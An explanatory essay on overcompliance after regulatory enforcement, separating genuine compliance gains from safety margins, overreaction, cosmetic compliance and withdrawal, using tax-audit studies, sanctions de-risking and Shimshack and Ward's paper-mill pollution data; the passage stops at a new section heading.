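# Overcompliance after regulatory enforcement, and how to tell it from genuine compliance gains

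## What counts as overcompliance, and what can be mistaken for it

Overcompliance is conduct that goes beyond what a rule requires. A paper mill that discharges a third of the pollution its permit allows is overcomplying, and so is a bank that turns away customers it could lawfully serve. Overcompliance often follows an enforcement action, which is an audit, inspection, investigation, order or fine that applies a rule to a particular firm or person. A firm that has stopped breaking a rule can produce the same figures as one that never broke it but now stays needlessly far from the limit. Measuring what enforcement achieves requires telling the two apart in any industry, including AI development.

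Suppose a tax authority audits one group of people but not a similar group, and the audited group afterwards reports $1,000 more taxable income per person. That difference alone can't show whether the audited people stopped hiding income or were scared into giving up deductions they were entitled to, which would be overcompliance.

In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) studied a similar real case. They compared people whom the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited at random with a random sample of other filers. Pooling three of the four yearly waves of audits, they found that an audit raised reported taxable income by $1,109 a year.

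### Who reacts, and whom the authority picks

An audit can change the behaviour of the person audited, which economists call specific deterrence, and of others who might be audited, which they call general deterrence. The $1,000 measures only specific deterrence. If the unaudited group heard about the audits and became more careful too, the gap between the groups would understate the audits' effect.

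Most tax audits are risk-based, meaning that the authority chooses its targets because it suspects something (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025, *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*). In a random audit, the authority draws targets by lot, so only chance separates the audited from the rest. The British tax authority has run both kinds at the same time. According to *How long lasting are the effects of audits*, it selected an average of 2,827 people a year by lot, each taxpayer having the same chance, and about 162,500 cases a year for targeted audits. Fewer than one audit in fifty was random. Officials dropped a few cases after the random draw, so the study used people audited under the same programme in later years as its comparison group.

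People do not always recognise a random audit as random. *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance* (Wood and Grose, 2019) describes how the US Federal Election Commission randomly selected 10% of House seats for audit after the 1976 elections and named the members only once their audits were complete. Of those audits, 57% found no violation, but inattentive voters may have assumed that the Commission suspected every member on the list. California's campaign finance regulator draws its audits in public, which probably reduces such misunderstanding. Somebody who mistakes a random audit for an accusation, or expects others to, has a reason to react more strongly than the facts warrant.

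### Five responses that look alike

A genuine compliance gain is a fall in actual violations, as when a workshop fits a guard to a saw it had been running without one. Researchers need evidence beyond the firm's own account to detect such a gain. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had visited at random with 409 matched workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. Injuries reflect hazards much more directly than a safety manual does, although they are not violations and an employer can fail to record them.

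A safety margin is a gap that a firm deliberately keeps between its target and the legal limit because outcomes vary by chance. For example, a mill with a limit of 100 kilograms a day might aim for 60 because a cold week can upset the microorganisms that clean its wastewater. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, call this "statistical over-compliance", where a plant is usually far below its limit but might still exceed it. In their records of American pulp and paper mills, about half of all violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from plants whose median discharge was below half the limit.

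Overreaction is a response larger than the firm would choose if it knew the true risk and consequences of enforcement. *Much Ado About Nothing?* (Antill and Kalmenovitz, 2024) gives an example from Washington lobbying, where federal auditors check randomly chosen pairs of lobbying firms and clients. After an audit, the client pays less for the same amount of work. Antill and Kalmenovitz estimate that clients hardly mind being audited, but that lobbying firms think they mind more than they do.

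Discharge or price records alone are not enough to tell an overreaction from a safety margin, because the difference depends on what the managers believe and whether they are right. A mill that cuts its discharge to 60 kilograms is keeping a safety margin if its managers chose that level because they correctly judged its bad weeks, but it is overreacting if they chose it because they wrongly believe that one fine means monthly inspections from now on.

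Cosmetic compliance changes a firm's documents or reports but not the regulated conduct. For example, a firm might rewrite its safety manual while work on the shop floor stays the same. Self-reported figures are a poor way to detect this. In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2013) analysed a small field experiment by the Norwegian environmental regulator in which on-site audits found more violations than the firms' self-audits. A drop in the violations that firms report may therefore be only a drop in reporting.

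Withdrawal means giving up a lawful activity, customer or claim to avoid enforcement risk. For example, a bank might close the accounts of all its money-transfer businesses when it could have checked each one. Banks call this "de-risking", and *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (2024) treats the loss of access to financial services as one of its main consequences. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier, 2023) describes an American bank that ends all business with a Russian bank although the sanctions prohibit only certain account services. A compliance report would show no violations involving the dropped customers, so withdrawal would look like perfect compliance.

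Withdrawal and genuine compliance gains can also be mistaken for each other. DeBacker and colleagues found that audited people with income from their own business were much less likely to report any such income in later years. They offer three possible reasons. Higher tax may have made the business not worth running, which would be withdrawal. Or the audit may have exposed bogus losses or shown that the person was really an employee, and in either case the business's disappearance from the tax return would be a correction. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

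The five labels can overlap because overreaction describes the belief behind a change, while the others mostly describe the change itself. The IRS told people in its letters that it had selected them at random for research, so a fully rational reader had no reason to expect another audit soon. Reported income rose anyway, and DeBacker and colleagues suspect that many recipients misunderstood. If someone overestimated the risk and therefore stopped hiding income, the response was both an overreaction and a genuine compliance gain.

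### Splitting the $1,000

A little accounting makes the problem exact. Let *L* be the true liability, here the taxable income that the law requires a person to report. Let *S* be the shortfall, the amount by which the person reports too little, and *E* the excess, the amount by which the person reports too much. One return can contain both, for instance a hidden cash job and a forgotten deduction. The reported amount *R* is then

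*R* = *L* − *S* + *E*

and any change in it breaks down in the same way:

Δ*R* = Δ*L* − Δ*S* + Δ*E*

In the opening case, Δ*R*, the audited group's change relative to the unaudited group's, is $1,000. Suppose that true income did not change, the shortfall fell by $700 and the excess rose by $300. Then Δ*R* = 0 − (−$700) + $300 = $1,000, of which $700 is a genuine compliance gain and $300 is new excess. A researcher who counted the full $1,000 as a compliance gain would overstate the gain by about 43%.

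Other splits fit the $1,000 equally well. An audit that teaches people the rules might cut the shortfall by $1,200 and the excess by $200, in which case $1,000 understates the gain. Reported income gives one equation with three unknowns. Random selection helps with one of them, *L*, because a good year for wages raises it in both groups alike. But *L* can still differ between the groups if the audit changes what people actually do.

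A rise in reported taxable income does not by itself show whether compliance improved. DeBacker and colleagues found that charitable deductions fell by roughly $300 to $400 a year after an audit, which raises reported taxable income by the same amount whatever the reason for the drop. If the donations people stopped claiming were made up, underreporting of taxable income fell. If people kept giving but stopped claiming the deductions, overreporting rose. If they gave less, their true taxable income rose because they had less to deduct.

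Audits find errors in both directions. Of the returns on which IRS examiners changed taxable income, about 83% had reported too little, by $5,209 on average, and about 17% too much, by $1,471. Because there was far more underreporting than overreporting to correct, honesty is the better first guess about the $1,109. It is still a guess, because these figures describe the audited returns and not later ones. It would take a re-audit, a later audit of the same people, to find out how the two kinds of error changed afterwards.

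British evidence points the same way. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 randomly audited returns and found that only people whose returns contained errors changed their later reports. If fear of the auditor alone had caused the rise in reporting, some people with clean returns should have reported more too. The result still does not rule out overcorrection by people whose errors were found. Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, also used random British audits but found that people with clean returns became less compliant afterwards while people with faulty returns became more compliant, changes that an average across both groups would hide.

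The identity also assumes that *L* has a definite value. That is mostly reasonable for income tax but often not for sanctions, as one of Verdier's examples shows. An American company owns part of a Russian joint venture whose chief executive is American. The venture may lawfully sell to sanctioned Russian customers, but she may not take part in the sale. If competent lawyers cannot say whether she can step aside from those deals while running the venture, or whether the US Treasury would believe that she had, nobody can say exactly where overcompliance begins. A company that leaves Russia altogether may then be doing little more than the Treasury would have demanded.

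### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Everything so far has assumed that the audited and unaudited groups were alike before the audit. Under risk-based enforcement they are not, because the authority audits where it expects trouble (selection). Audits also tend to follow an unusually bad year, and such years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whether or not anyone intervenes (regression to the mean).

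In an invented example, a hundred workplaces are equally safe, each averaging four injuries a year, and only luck makes their yearly counts differ. Inspectors visit the ten with the highest counts. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent accidents, those ten average nearly eight injuries each that year. The next year they average about four. In a before-and-after comparison, the inspections would appear to have halved the injury rate, though they had no effect.

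Real programmes pick their targets in a similar way. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a US federal scheme that sends inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Many of these workplaces are surely dangerous year after year, so the illusion would be smaller than in the invented example, but some of the fall in injury rates after an inspection would have happened anyway.

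Comparing the punished with the unpunished tends to err in the opposite direction. In Shimshack and Ward's pollution data, mills fined in the past year had higher median discharges than other mills in the same state, by about 8 percentage points of the permitted amount for oxygen-depleting waste and 18 for suspended solids. Compared with its own average, however, a recently fined mill discharged about 6 and 9 points less, respectively. Shimshack and Ward give the natural explanation that regulators single out the worse polluters, though the two calculations also differ in other ways (the first uses medians, the second means). Comparing a mill with its own average, rather than with the month that drew the fine, also removes much of the regression to the mean.

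Researchers with data only from risk-based audits can try to build a comparison group. Beer and colleagues reweighted unaudited American taxpayers to resemble audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the risk score the IRS uses to choose whom to audit. They then compared changes in reported tax rather than levels. As a check, they looked at audits that began only after the person had filed the next year's return. The audit could not have affected that return, so any difference in it would indicate a bad match. The method still depends on the 200 variables capturing whatever drew the examiner's attention, an assumption that random audits don't require.

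### Whether the excess is waste

Overcompliance is not necessarily a mistake. A legal pollution limit may be laxer than the point at which further clean-up costs more than it is worth. In that case, the benefits of a mill going beyond its permit can exceed the cost of the extra clean-up. Shimshack and Ward suggest that this is true of the reductions that follow fines, provided the standards are not already too tight. They measured discharges but did not estimate the value of the cleaner water or the cost of the clean-up.

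Overcompliance on a tax return moves money from a person to the treasury, without an environmental gain such as cleaner water. When the person gives up a benefit they are entitled to, it can also defeat the purpose of the law. For example, the earned income tax credit tops up the pay of low earners in the United States, and DeBacker and colleagues found that people were less likely to claim it after an audit. If the abandoned claims were unlawful, the audits worked, but each lawful claim abandoned is a loss to a household the credit was meant to help. The study does not show how many of the abandoned claims were lawful.

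Whether overcompliance with sanctions is excessive depends on whose interests one counts. Verdier argues that caution is a rational response to unclear rules, and that governments have reasons to leave the rules unclear, since precise rules also help people who want to evade them. He concludes that it is hard to call the present level of overcompliance too high from the policymakers' point of view. But he sees a case for clearer rules and easier approval of some transactions, because overcompliance also harms innocent third parties, including people who depend on transactions that humanitarian exceptions allow but cautious banks may refuse to handle.

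## Why firms go further than the law requires: the economic theory

In the simplest economic model of enforcement, no firm overcomplies. Each firm knows the limit, controls its discharge exactly and risks a fine only if it exceeds the limit. Cleaning up costs money, so a firm that decides to obey cuts its discharge only to the limit. A firm that is below the limit for some other reason faces no fine, so tougher enforcement gives it no reason to go lower.

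This does not fit what Shimshack and Ward found at American paper mills. Plants already well below their limits cut their discharges further after the regulator fined someone else. Firms may also be cleaner than the law requires for other reasons, for example because their customers prefer clean producers or because they bought oversized equipment in case the limits tighten. But Shimshack and Ward argue that such influences change too slowly to explain much of a shift within a year of a fine.

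### A target below the limit

Chance changes the calculation. A mill can choose a target, *z*, but its actual discharge varies around that target. Suppose that the limit is 100, that the mill would discharge 150 if it did nothing, and that each unit it removes costs 1. The regulator charges a fine of 1,000 for a violation of any size, but it doesn't fine every violation. The mill thinks that the regulator fines a violation with probability *P*. Its expected cost is then

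*C*(*z*) = (150 − *z*) + 1,000 × *P* × Pr(discharge above 100)

If the variation is normal with a standard deviation of 10, cost is lowest where

1 = 1,000 × *P* × φ((100 − *z*)/10) / 10

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The left side is the cost of removing one more unit, and the right side is the expected fine that removing it avoids. Shimshack and Ward write the right side as *P* × *F*′(*z*), where *F*(*z*) is the expected fine if the regulator punished every violation.

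With *P* = 0.1, φ must equal 0.1, which happens 1.66 standard deviations below the limit, so the best target is about 83.4. With *P* = 0.2, the best target is about 79.6. The table gives these results and a few variations.

| Perceived chance of a fine per violation | Standard deviation of discharge | Best target | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 83.4 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 79.6 | 2.1% |
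| 0.1 | 5 | 89.8 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 76.5 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 150 (no clean-up) | 89% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 150 (no clean-up) | nearly 100% |

More noise makes a wider safety margin worthwhile, but only up to a point. At a standard deviation of 40, removing a unit of pollution barely changes the chance of a violation, so the mill does best to save its money and pay the occasional fine. It does the same if it thinks fines are rare enough.

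Now suppose the managers believe *P* is 0.2 when it is really 0.1. The extra 3.7 units they remove (before rounding) are overreaction. A second mill, whose regulator does fine one violation in five, would choose the same target. So would a third, whose regulator fines one in ten but charges 2,000, because the target depends only on *P* multiplied by the fine. The discharge records of all three mills would look the same.

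The overreacting mill may never notice its mistake. It spends 3.7 more on cleanup and saves about 2.7 in expected fines, so it loses about 1 on a total cost of about 71. Total cost changes little near the best target, so a firm has little reason to investigate an error like this.

### Two pollutants from one process

A paper mill can also cut a pollutant without intending to, because the microorganisms in its treatment tanks remove oxygen-depleting waste and suspended solids together. Economists call this joint production. If one unit of treatment removes one unit of each pollutant, the mill should keep treating until the cost of another unit equals the sum of the expected fines that unit avoids for both pollutants.

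Suppose the mill is close to its limit for oxygen-depleting waste but so far below its limit for solids that a violation is practically impossible. When *P* doubles, the mill increases treatment to reduce its oxygen-depleting waste, and the same treatment also reduces solids. A researcher who looked only at solids might conclude that the mill was overreacting to a risk it does not face, but the drop in solids cost the mill nothing extra.

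Shimshack and Ward found signs of this. After a fine elsewhere in the state, discharges of solids fell more at mills with a higher risk of violating the limit for oxygen-depleting waste. A mill's risk of violating the solids limit itself made no detectable difference.

### What a fine teaches, and for how long

The model so far takes *P* as given. Shimshack and Ward assume that mills learn it from the regulator's recent behaviour, including fines on other mills. An invented example shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose a mill believes there is a 20% chance that its regulator is strict and fines 30% of violations, and an 80% chance that it is lax and fines 5%. Then *P* = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1.

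The regulator now fines a neighbouring mill for a violation. A strict regulator is six times as likely as a lax one to do this, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this regulator is strict rises from 20% to 60%. *P* becomes 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and the best target falls from 83.4 to 79.6 after a single fine on another company.

If the regulator is in fact lax, the mill is overreacting, even though its managers reasoned correctly. Overreaction therefore isn't evidence that managers are irrational or panicking.

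Leniency lowers *P* more slowly than a fine raises it. Each unfined violation the mill sees cuts the odds it puts on the regulator being strict by about a quarter, so it would take six to bring *P* back to about 0.1. Where violations are rare, that could take years. But regulators change with local politics and budgets, which makes old fines less informative. Shimshack and Ward treat the threat as high for twelve months after a fine, because earlier research suggested that the effect fades quickly after that. Learning can also lower *P* from the start, for instance when an auditor misses what a taxpayer was hiding. This may be one reason compliance sometimes falls after tax audits.

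Deterrence can also outlast a crackdown because of the regulator's own costs, as Dilmé and Garrett (2015) argue in *Residual Deterrence*. In their model, one regulator faces a succession of firms, each of which decides once whether to offend. A firm gains π if it gets away with the offence and loses γ if caught. The regulator pays *i* to inspect and gains *y* from a conviction. Without further costs, the regulator inspects with probability π/(π + γ) and firms offend with probability *i*/*y*, regardless of any earlier convictions. If π = 1, γ = 4, *i* = 1 and *y* = 5, both probabilities are one in five.

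Dilmé and Garrett then make it costly for the regulator to start or stop inspecting, because it must move staff and learn about a market. With these switching costs, firms hold back for several periods after a conviction before offending resumes at a steady rate. The mechanism is easiest to see when firms differ in how much they gain from offending. A conviction shows firms that the regulator is inspecting, and the switching costs give it a reason to continue even though it will find few offences. As time passes without another conviction, firms think it more likely that inspections have stopped. Firms hold back for longer when switching costs are higher.

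When all firms are alike, offending still drops after a conviction, even though the perceived chance of an inspection stays at one in five throughout, the level at which offending and obeying are equally attractive. A survey that found no change in what firms believe would therefore not rule out residual deterrence. A long period of restraint also does not show that firms have an exaggerated fear of the regulator.

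In the model, higher fines can also increase offending in the long run. Without switching costs, raising the penalty γ from 4 to 9 means the regulator needs to inspect only one time in ten to keep firms indifferent between offending and complying. With switching costs, fewer inspections lead to fewer convictions and fewer lulls in offending, so the average rate of offending rises. Dilmé and Garrett caution that this result is sensitive to the details of the model. The model also covers only whether firms offend, so something like the mill's safety margin is needed to explain how a lasting threat produces lasting overcompliance.

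### Paying to get off the watch list

An enforcement action can also change how closely the regulator watches a firm afterwards. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this to explain why many firms obey rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. Cason and Gangadharan tested his model in a laboratory (*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*).

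The regulator in Harrington's model sorts firms into a good group and a bad group. In the experiment, players in the good group faced a 20% chance of inspection each round and a fine of 50 for a violation. Players in the bad group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A player caught violating in the good group moved to the bad one, and a player found complying in the bad group had some chance of moving back.

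Suppose compliance costs 200 a round. The expected fine in the bad group is only 0.5 × 300 = 150, so violating is cheaper in any single round. But compliance also gives the player a chance of release. If a clean inspection brings release 90% of the time, and each round has a 10% chance of being the last, a player who complies until release and cheats in the good group can expect to pay about 877 in total. Violating in the bad group for the rest of the game has an expected cost of 1,500. If a clean inspection brings release only 10% of the time, the compliant strategy costs about 1,737, so violating is cheaper.

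A firm can therefore spend more than the expected fine without overreacting. An observer who multiplied the fine by the chance of inspection would get 150, see the firm spend 200 and wrongly conclude that it had overreacted out of fear. In the model, the improvement also doesn't last. With the 90% chance of release, a firm following the best strategy is in the good group and violating 69% of the time.

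Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make 61 choices each, at several compliance costs. When compliance cost 200, students in the bad group violated 49% of the time with the low chance of release and 37% of the time with the high one. The model predicted 100% and 0%. The prospect of release reduced violations, but by much less than it would have if everyone had calculated correctly.

About half of the choices in the low-release condition were compliant, although violating was cheaper. Risk aversion does not seem to explain this, since Cason and Gangadharan's best estimate of it was zero. A model in which people make mistakes, and make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones, fitted the data well. Some excess compliance at real firms could have the same cause, especially where being a little too careful costs as little as it does for the mill. However, students playing for about $13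 are a weak guide to how corporate compliance departments behave. The sorting looks more realistic, because Cason and Gangadharan cite field data in which American pulp and paper mills faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after an inspector had found a violation.

### When the rule itself is vague

The mill knows its limit, but many laws demand "reasonable" care or forbid a "substantial" effect, and a firm learns exactly where the line was only when a court or an agency decides its case. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) examines how this uncertainty affects behaviour, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) treats it more formally. A 1985 working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell), gives the derivation.

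Their "overcompliance" means more care than is best for society as a whole, whereas the mill's overcompliance was relative to its legal limit. Let *x* be how risky the conduct is, for example a driver's speed. The driver gains *B*(*x*) from it, other people suffer expected harm *H*(*x*), and a court holds the driver liable for that harm with probability *q*(*x*), which rises with speed. At the socially best speed, *x*\*, the driver's gain from going slightly faster equals the extra harm, so *B*′(*x*\*) = *H*′(*x*\*). But the driver maximises *B*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)*H*(*x*). Starting from the best speed, the private gain from going slightly faster is

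[1 − *q*(*x*\*)] *H*′(*x*\*) − *q*′(*x*\*) *H*(*x*\*)

If this is positive, the driver goes too fast, and if it is negative, too slowly.

In a hypothetical example of the two forces, the best speed is 50 miles per hour, expected harm at that speed is $100, and slowing down by one mile per hour prevents $8 of harm but costs the driver $8 of time. Courts disagree about what speed is reasonable, but their views centre on 50, so a driver at that speed has a 50% chance of being liable. At those odds, slowing down by one mile per hour saves the driver only $4 of the $8 in harm, and this dilution encourages speeding.

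Slowing down also makes the court less likely to hold the driver liable. If the courts' standards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 miles per hour, driving one mile per hour slower cuts the chance of liability by about 8 percentage points, which is worth $8. The total saving is $12 against a cost of $8, so the driver goes too slowly. If the standard deviation is 20, the chance of liability falls by only 2 points. The total saving is then $6, which is less than the cost, so the driver goes too fast. The saving equals the cost at a standard deviation of about 10.

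Moderate vagueness thus leads to too much care and extreme vagueness to too little, much as the mill widened its margin when its discharge became noisier but gave up when the noise became extreme. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, similarly concludes that excessive care generally predominates unless decision-makers' views vary a great deal. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk aversion strengthens the tendency towards excessive care.

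The result conflicts with the traditional advice to divide the penalty by the probability of punishment so that offenders cannot profit from the chance of escaping. Following that advice in the driving example would mean doubling the damages. The right correction is to cut them by a third when the standard deviation is 5, because the driver is already too careful, and to raise them by a third when it is 20.

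All of this depends on liability jumping at the legal limit. Schwartz describes an objection by Kahan and Grady, who assume that a careless person pays only for harm that proper care would have prevented. Kahan's example is a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. The best height is ten feet, but every court wrongly demands eleven. If the owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, paying is cheaper than building higher, so the owner keeps the ten-foot fence. Under this rule, uncertainty can produce too little care but never too much. Schwartz finds the objection persuasive in principle, but thinks courts may hold people liable for all the harm when they cannot tell which part was preventable. A fixed fine creates the jump automatically, since the mill owes the full 1,000 for exceeding its limit by a single unit.

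Excessive care also requires behavior that people can adjust by degrees. Schwartz contrasts Craswell and Calfee's approach with models in which people can only obey or disobey. In those models, both kinds of court error reduce compliance, because acquitting the guilty lowers the expected penalty for disobeying and punishing the innocent reduces the benefit of obeying.

Vague rules can harm firms even when they change firms' conduct only slightly. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov consider regulators that concentrate on the worst violations. Their 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that regulators may do this because such violations are easier to prove or bring in more money. A vaguer rule raises the chance that a firm will turn out to be far over the legal line, which is expensive, and the chance that it will be far within it, which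 earns the firm nothing. Adjusting its conduct slightly does little to reduce the loss. Baker and Raskolnikov think this helps explain why large companies lobby for clear rules, even if those rules are less favourable to them.

### When the extra care is worth its cost

The mill that wrongly believed *P* was 0.2 removed 3.7 extra units at a cost of 1 each. If each unit of pollution does 1.5 of harm, the mistake leaves society about 1.9 better off; if each does 0.5, society is about 1.9 worse off. The fines the mill avoids do not count, because a fine only moves money from the mill to the state. Whether a safety margin is efficient therefore depends on how the harm it prevents compares with its cost, not on whether the firm judged it correctly.

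When joint production means that cutting one pollutant also cuts another, the benefit has to include both reductions. Some precautions also cause harm. In Előd Takáts's model of bank reporting, banks that fear fines file so many reports of suspicious transactions that the authorities struggle to pick out the important ones.

A regulator that expects safety margins can allow for them when it sets the limit. If it wants the mill with *P* = 0.1 to aim for 100, it can set the limit at about 116.6. The regulator would then have planned the overcompliance that appears in the mill's records. Calfee and Craswell reach a similar conclusion for vague standards, where relaxing the standard usually makes people less careful, though by less than the change in the standard. But one limit can't suit every firm. In the table, the best margin ranges from about 10 units for the steadiest mill to more than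 23 for one with four times as much noise.

For many rules, nobody knows what the best conduct would be. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, cites American companies that move abroad to cut their taxes. Congress spared them a punitive tax regime if they had "substantial business activities" in the new country, but no economic theory establishes how much activity there would be best for society. He proposes measuring compliance by how likely the authorities are to accept a company's position as lawful. In his simulations, clearer rules generally lead to more compliance in this sense. He also expects compliance with a vague rule to decline over time if the government stays silent, because companies will press their lawyers to accept less and less as sufficient.

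## Pollution fines: evidence from plant records

Overcompliance is easier to measure under American wastewater permits than under vague rules, because the permits set numerical limits and large plants must report how much they discharge every month. Shimshack and Ward (2008) used these reports to test whether fines lead paper mills to go further below limits they already meet.

The data cover 251 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 28 states for 168 months, from 1990 to 1996 and from 1998 to 2004. (The public database no longer held 1997 when the researchers collected the later years.) Monthly discharges averaged 38% of a mill's permitted amount for oxygen-depleting waste and 31% for suspended solids, and about 1% of mills were in violation in a typical month. State regulators issued only 39 relevant fines over the period, with a median of $9,000 and a mean of about $32,700.

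### When the state fines another mill

Shimshack and Ward used a "regulator reputation" variable as a proxy for how threatening the regulator looked to a mill. It equals 1 if the state fined another mill in the previous 12 months, and 0 otherwise. Fines were rare, but the variable equals 1 in 8.8% of the monthly observations because one fine counts for every other mill in the state. It captures general deterrence, and a separate variable captures a fine on the mill itself.

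Comparing mills in states with a recent fine to all other mills would be misleading, because only 13 of the 28 states issued any fines, and mills in those 13 committed two to four times as many violations as mills elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward therefore used fixed effects, which measure each mill's discharges against its own average. They also included a separate steady trend for each mill and adjusted for the year, the season and inspections, so that gradual improvements in technology don't count as an effect of fines.

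After one mill was fined, average discharges of oxygen-depleting waste and solids at the other mills in the state each fell by about 2.4 percentage points of the permitted amount. That is about 6% of the average discharge for oxygen-depleting waste and 8% for solids. The fined mill cut its discharges more, but in a state with nine mills, roughly the sample average, the other eight would together account for a reduction two to three times as large.

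The effect of a fine is a small part of the mills' overcompliance. They were already more than 60 points below their limits on average, and a fine widened the gap by 2.4 points. Shimshack and Ward do not try to explain the existing gap.

### Mills far below the limit

You can't tell from an average which plants responded. If discharge at ten mills, measured as a percentage of each mill's limit, falls by an average of 2.4 points, each mill may have cut 2.4 points. Or a single violator may have gone from 120% of its limit to 96% while the other nine did nothing, in which case the fall is only a compliance gain.

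Quantile regression can tell these cases apart because it estimates how a chosen point in the distribution changes, such as the median or the lower quartile (the level that a quarter of observations fall below). An ordinary regression estimates only how the average changes. The median and the lower quartile both fall if all ten mills respond, but neither changes if only the violator does.

The table shows the results, with every figure a percentage of the permitted amount.

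| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-depleting waste, level in the whole sample | 16.8 | 33.4 | 54.5 | 75.1 |
| Change after a fine on another mill | −2.6 | −2.3 | −3.9 | −4.1 |
| Suspended solids, level in the whole sample | 13.0 | 24.8 | 42.8 | 62.1 |
| Change after a fine on another mill | −2.2 | −3.5 | −5.3 | −5.7 |

All eight changes are statistically significant, and even the 90th percentile is well within the limit. Shimshack and Ward conclude that most of the reduction came from greater overcompliance rather than fewer violations.

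The absolute changes tend to be larger at the top of the distribution, as expected if mills closer to the limit have more to fear, though not all of these differences are statistically significant. Relative to the starting level, however, the lower quartile changed most, by roughly 16% for oxygen-depleting waste compared with 5% at the 90th percentile. This fits poorly with the safety-margin theory, because a mill at 17% of its limit should have little risk of exceeding it in a bad week.

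One reason for caution is that the mills in a given quantile can change from month to month. These regressions use a baseline for each state instead of each mill because Shimshack and Ward wanted to know what happened to the whole range of discharges in a state. With a baseline for each mill, the 90th percentile would describe a mill's bad months by its own standards. With a state baseline, the lower quartile could fall partly because mills with usually middling discharges had some very clean months. That would still be overcompliance, but by different mills from the ones that are usually cleanest.

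### Violations fell too

Fines also produced a genuine compliance gain, at least in the mills' own reports. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) looked only at whether mills violated their limits. Using records on 217 mills and 24 fines, they estimated that one more fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year.

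Nearly all of the reduction in violations came from the regulator's reputation. The reputation effect alone reduced violations by 64% on average, with estimates for individual cases ranging from 31% to 75%. Being the mill that paid the fine added little. In the second year the reputation effect shrank to 27%, and the underlying estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, although there were only 44 of them.

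A two-thirds fall in violations is consistent with a cut of only 6% or 8% in discharges, because when violations are rare accidents, a small drop in the usual discharge prevents a large share of them. In the worked example of the mill with a limit of 100, lowering the target from 83.4 to 79.6 more than halved the chance of a violation. The fall is also modest in absolute terms, since only slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation in an average month beforehand.

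### Accidents and shared treatment

Shimshack and Ward's 2008 study also tested why mills below the limit reacted. If they were guarding against accidents, a fine elsewhere should have the largest effect on mills with a high *F*′, the increase in the expected fine from a slightly higher target.

To estimate *F*′, Shimshack and Ward used the gaps between each mill's actual discharges and those their regression predicted to calculate how likely the mill was to exceed its limit by accident. They left out the month they were trying to explain. They tried both a flat fine for any violation and a fine that grows with the size of the violation. They then checked whether mills with a higher *F*′ cut their discharges more after another mill was fined.

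Mills at greater risk of accidental violations responded more strongly to both kinds of fine when the pollutant was oxygen-depleting waste, and this model explained the data better than one in which all mills respond equally. For suspended solids, the pattern was not statistically significant under either kind of fine, and only one of the two tests comparing the models favoured the accident explanation. The risk of accidental solids violations therefore can't explain why mills cut solids.

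Joint production can explain the fall in solids, because solids fell most at mills at risk of violating the limit for oxygen-depleting waste. A model that combined both risks performed better than the simple one for both pollutants. This makes sense because 62% of the months in which a mill violated a limit involved only oxygen-depleting waste, and 26% involved only solids.

Managers can foresee some of the variation that looks random to a researcher, so the estimates may exaggerate the risk of accidents. Shimshack and Ward reduced the variation by a quarter and then by half, and the result for oxygen-depleting waste held. Erratic mills may also be poorly maintained, and so able to cut pollution cheaply just by being more careful. Their stronger response would then be due to this low cost rather than a higher risk of accidents.

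### Whether the fines caused the fall

Regulators don't fine plants at random, and how researchers account for this can reverse their results. Gray and Shadbegian (2004), in *When and Why do Plants Comply?*, studied air pollution at 116 American paper mills. Using each mill's past enforcement record, they found that more enforcement was associated with less compliance, which they attribute to regulators targeting violators. The association became positive when they instead used enforcement predicted from the year, the state and the state's political support for environmental regulation.

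Studying the neighbours of a fined mill avoids much of this problem, since the state did not fine them. As a simple check on their regressions, Shimshack and Ward compared the neighbours' discharges in the year before and the year after each fine. Oxygen-depleting waste fell by 5.2% and solids by 9.6%. They also considered whether something like bad weather could have raised discharges across a state, prompted a fine and then passed. If so, unusually low discharges should tend to follow high ones, but they found no systematic sign of this.

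In another check, they shuffled the reputation variable at random among all the mills in each month, and the effect vanished. This makes a nationwide cause unlikely but does not rule out a change within the state, such as a new governor who appoints a tougher regulator and also puts pressure on mills in other ways. The fine would then be a sign of the tougher policy and only part of the cause.

The effect is probably also less certain than it looks. Shimshack and Ward had more than 30,000 monthly observations, but all the variation in the reputation variable comes from 39 fines in 13 states. Mills in the same state share the same fines, and probably the same weather and politics. The standard errors, as described, allow for some observations being noisier than others but not for this dependence. Shuffling among individual mills doesn't test for the dependence either, because it breaks up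 the state groups. Assigning the fines to randomly chosen states would have been a stricter test.

### Whether the reports were honest

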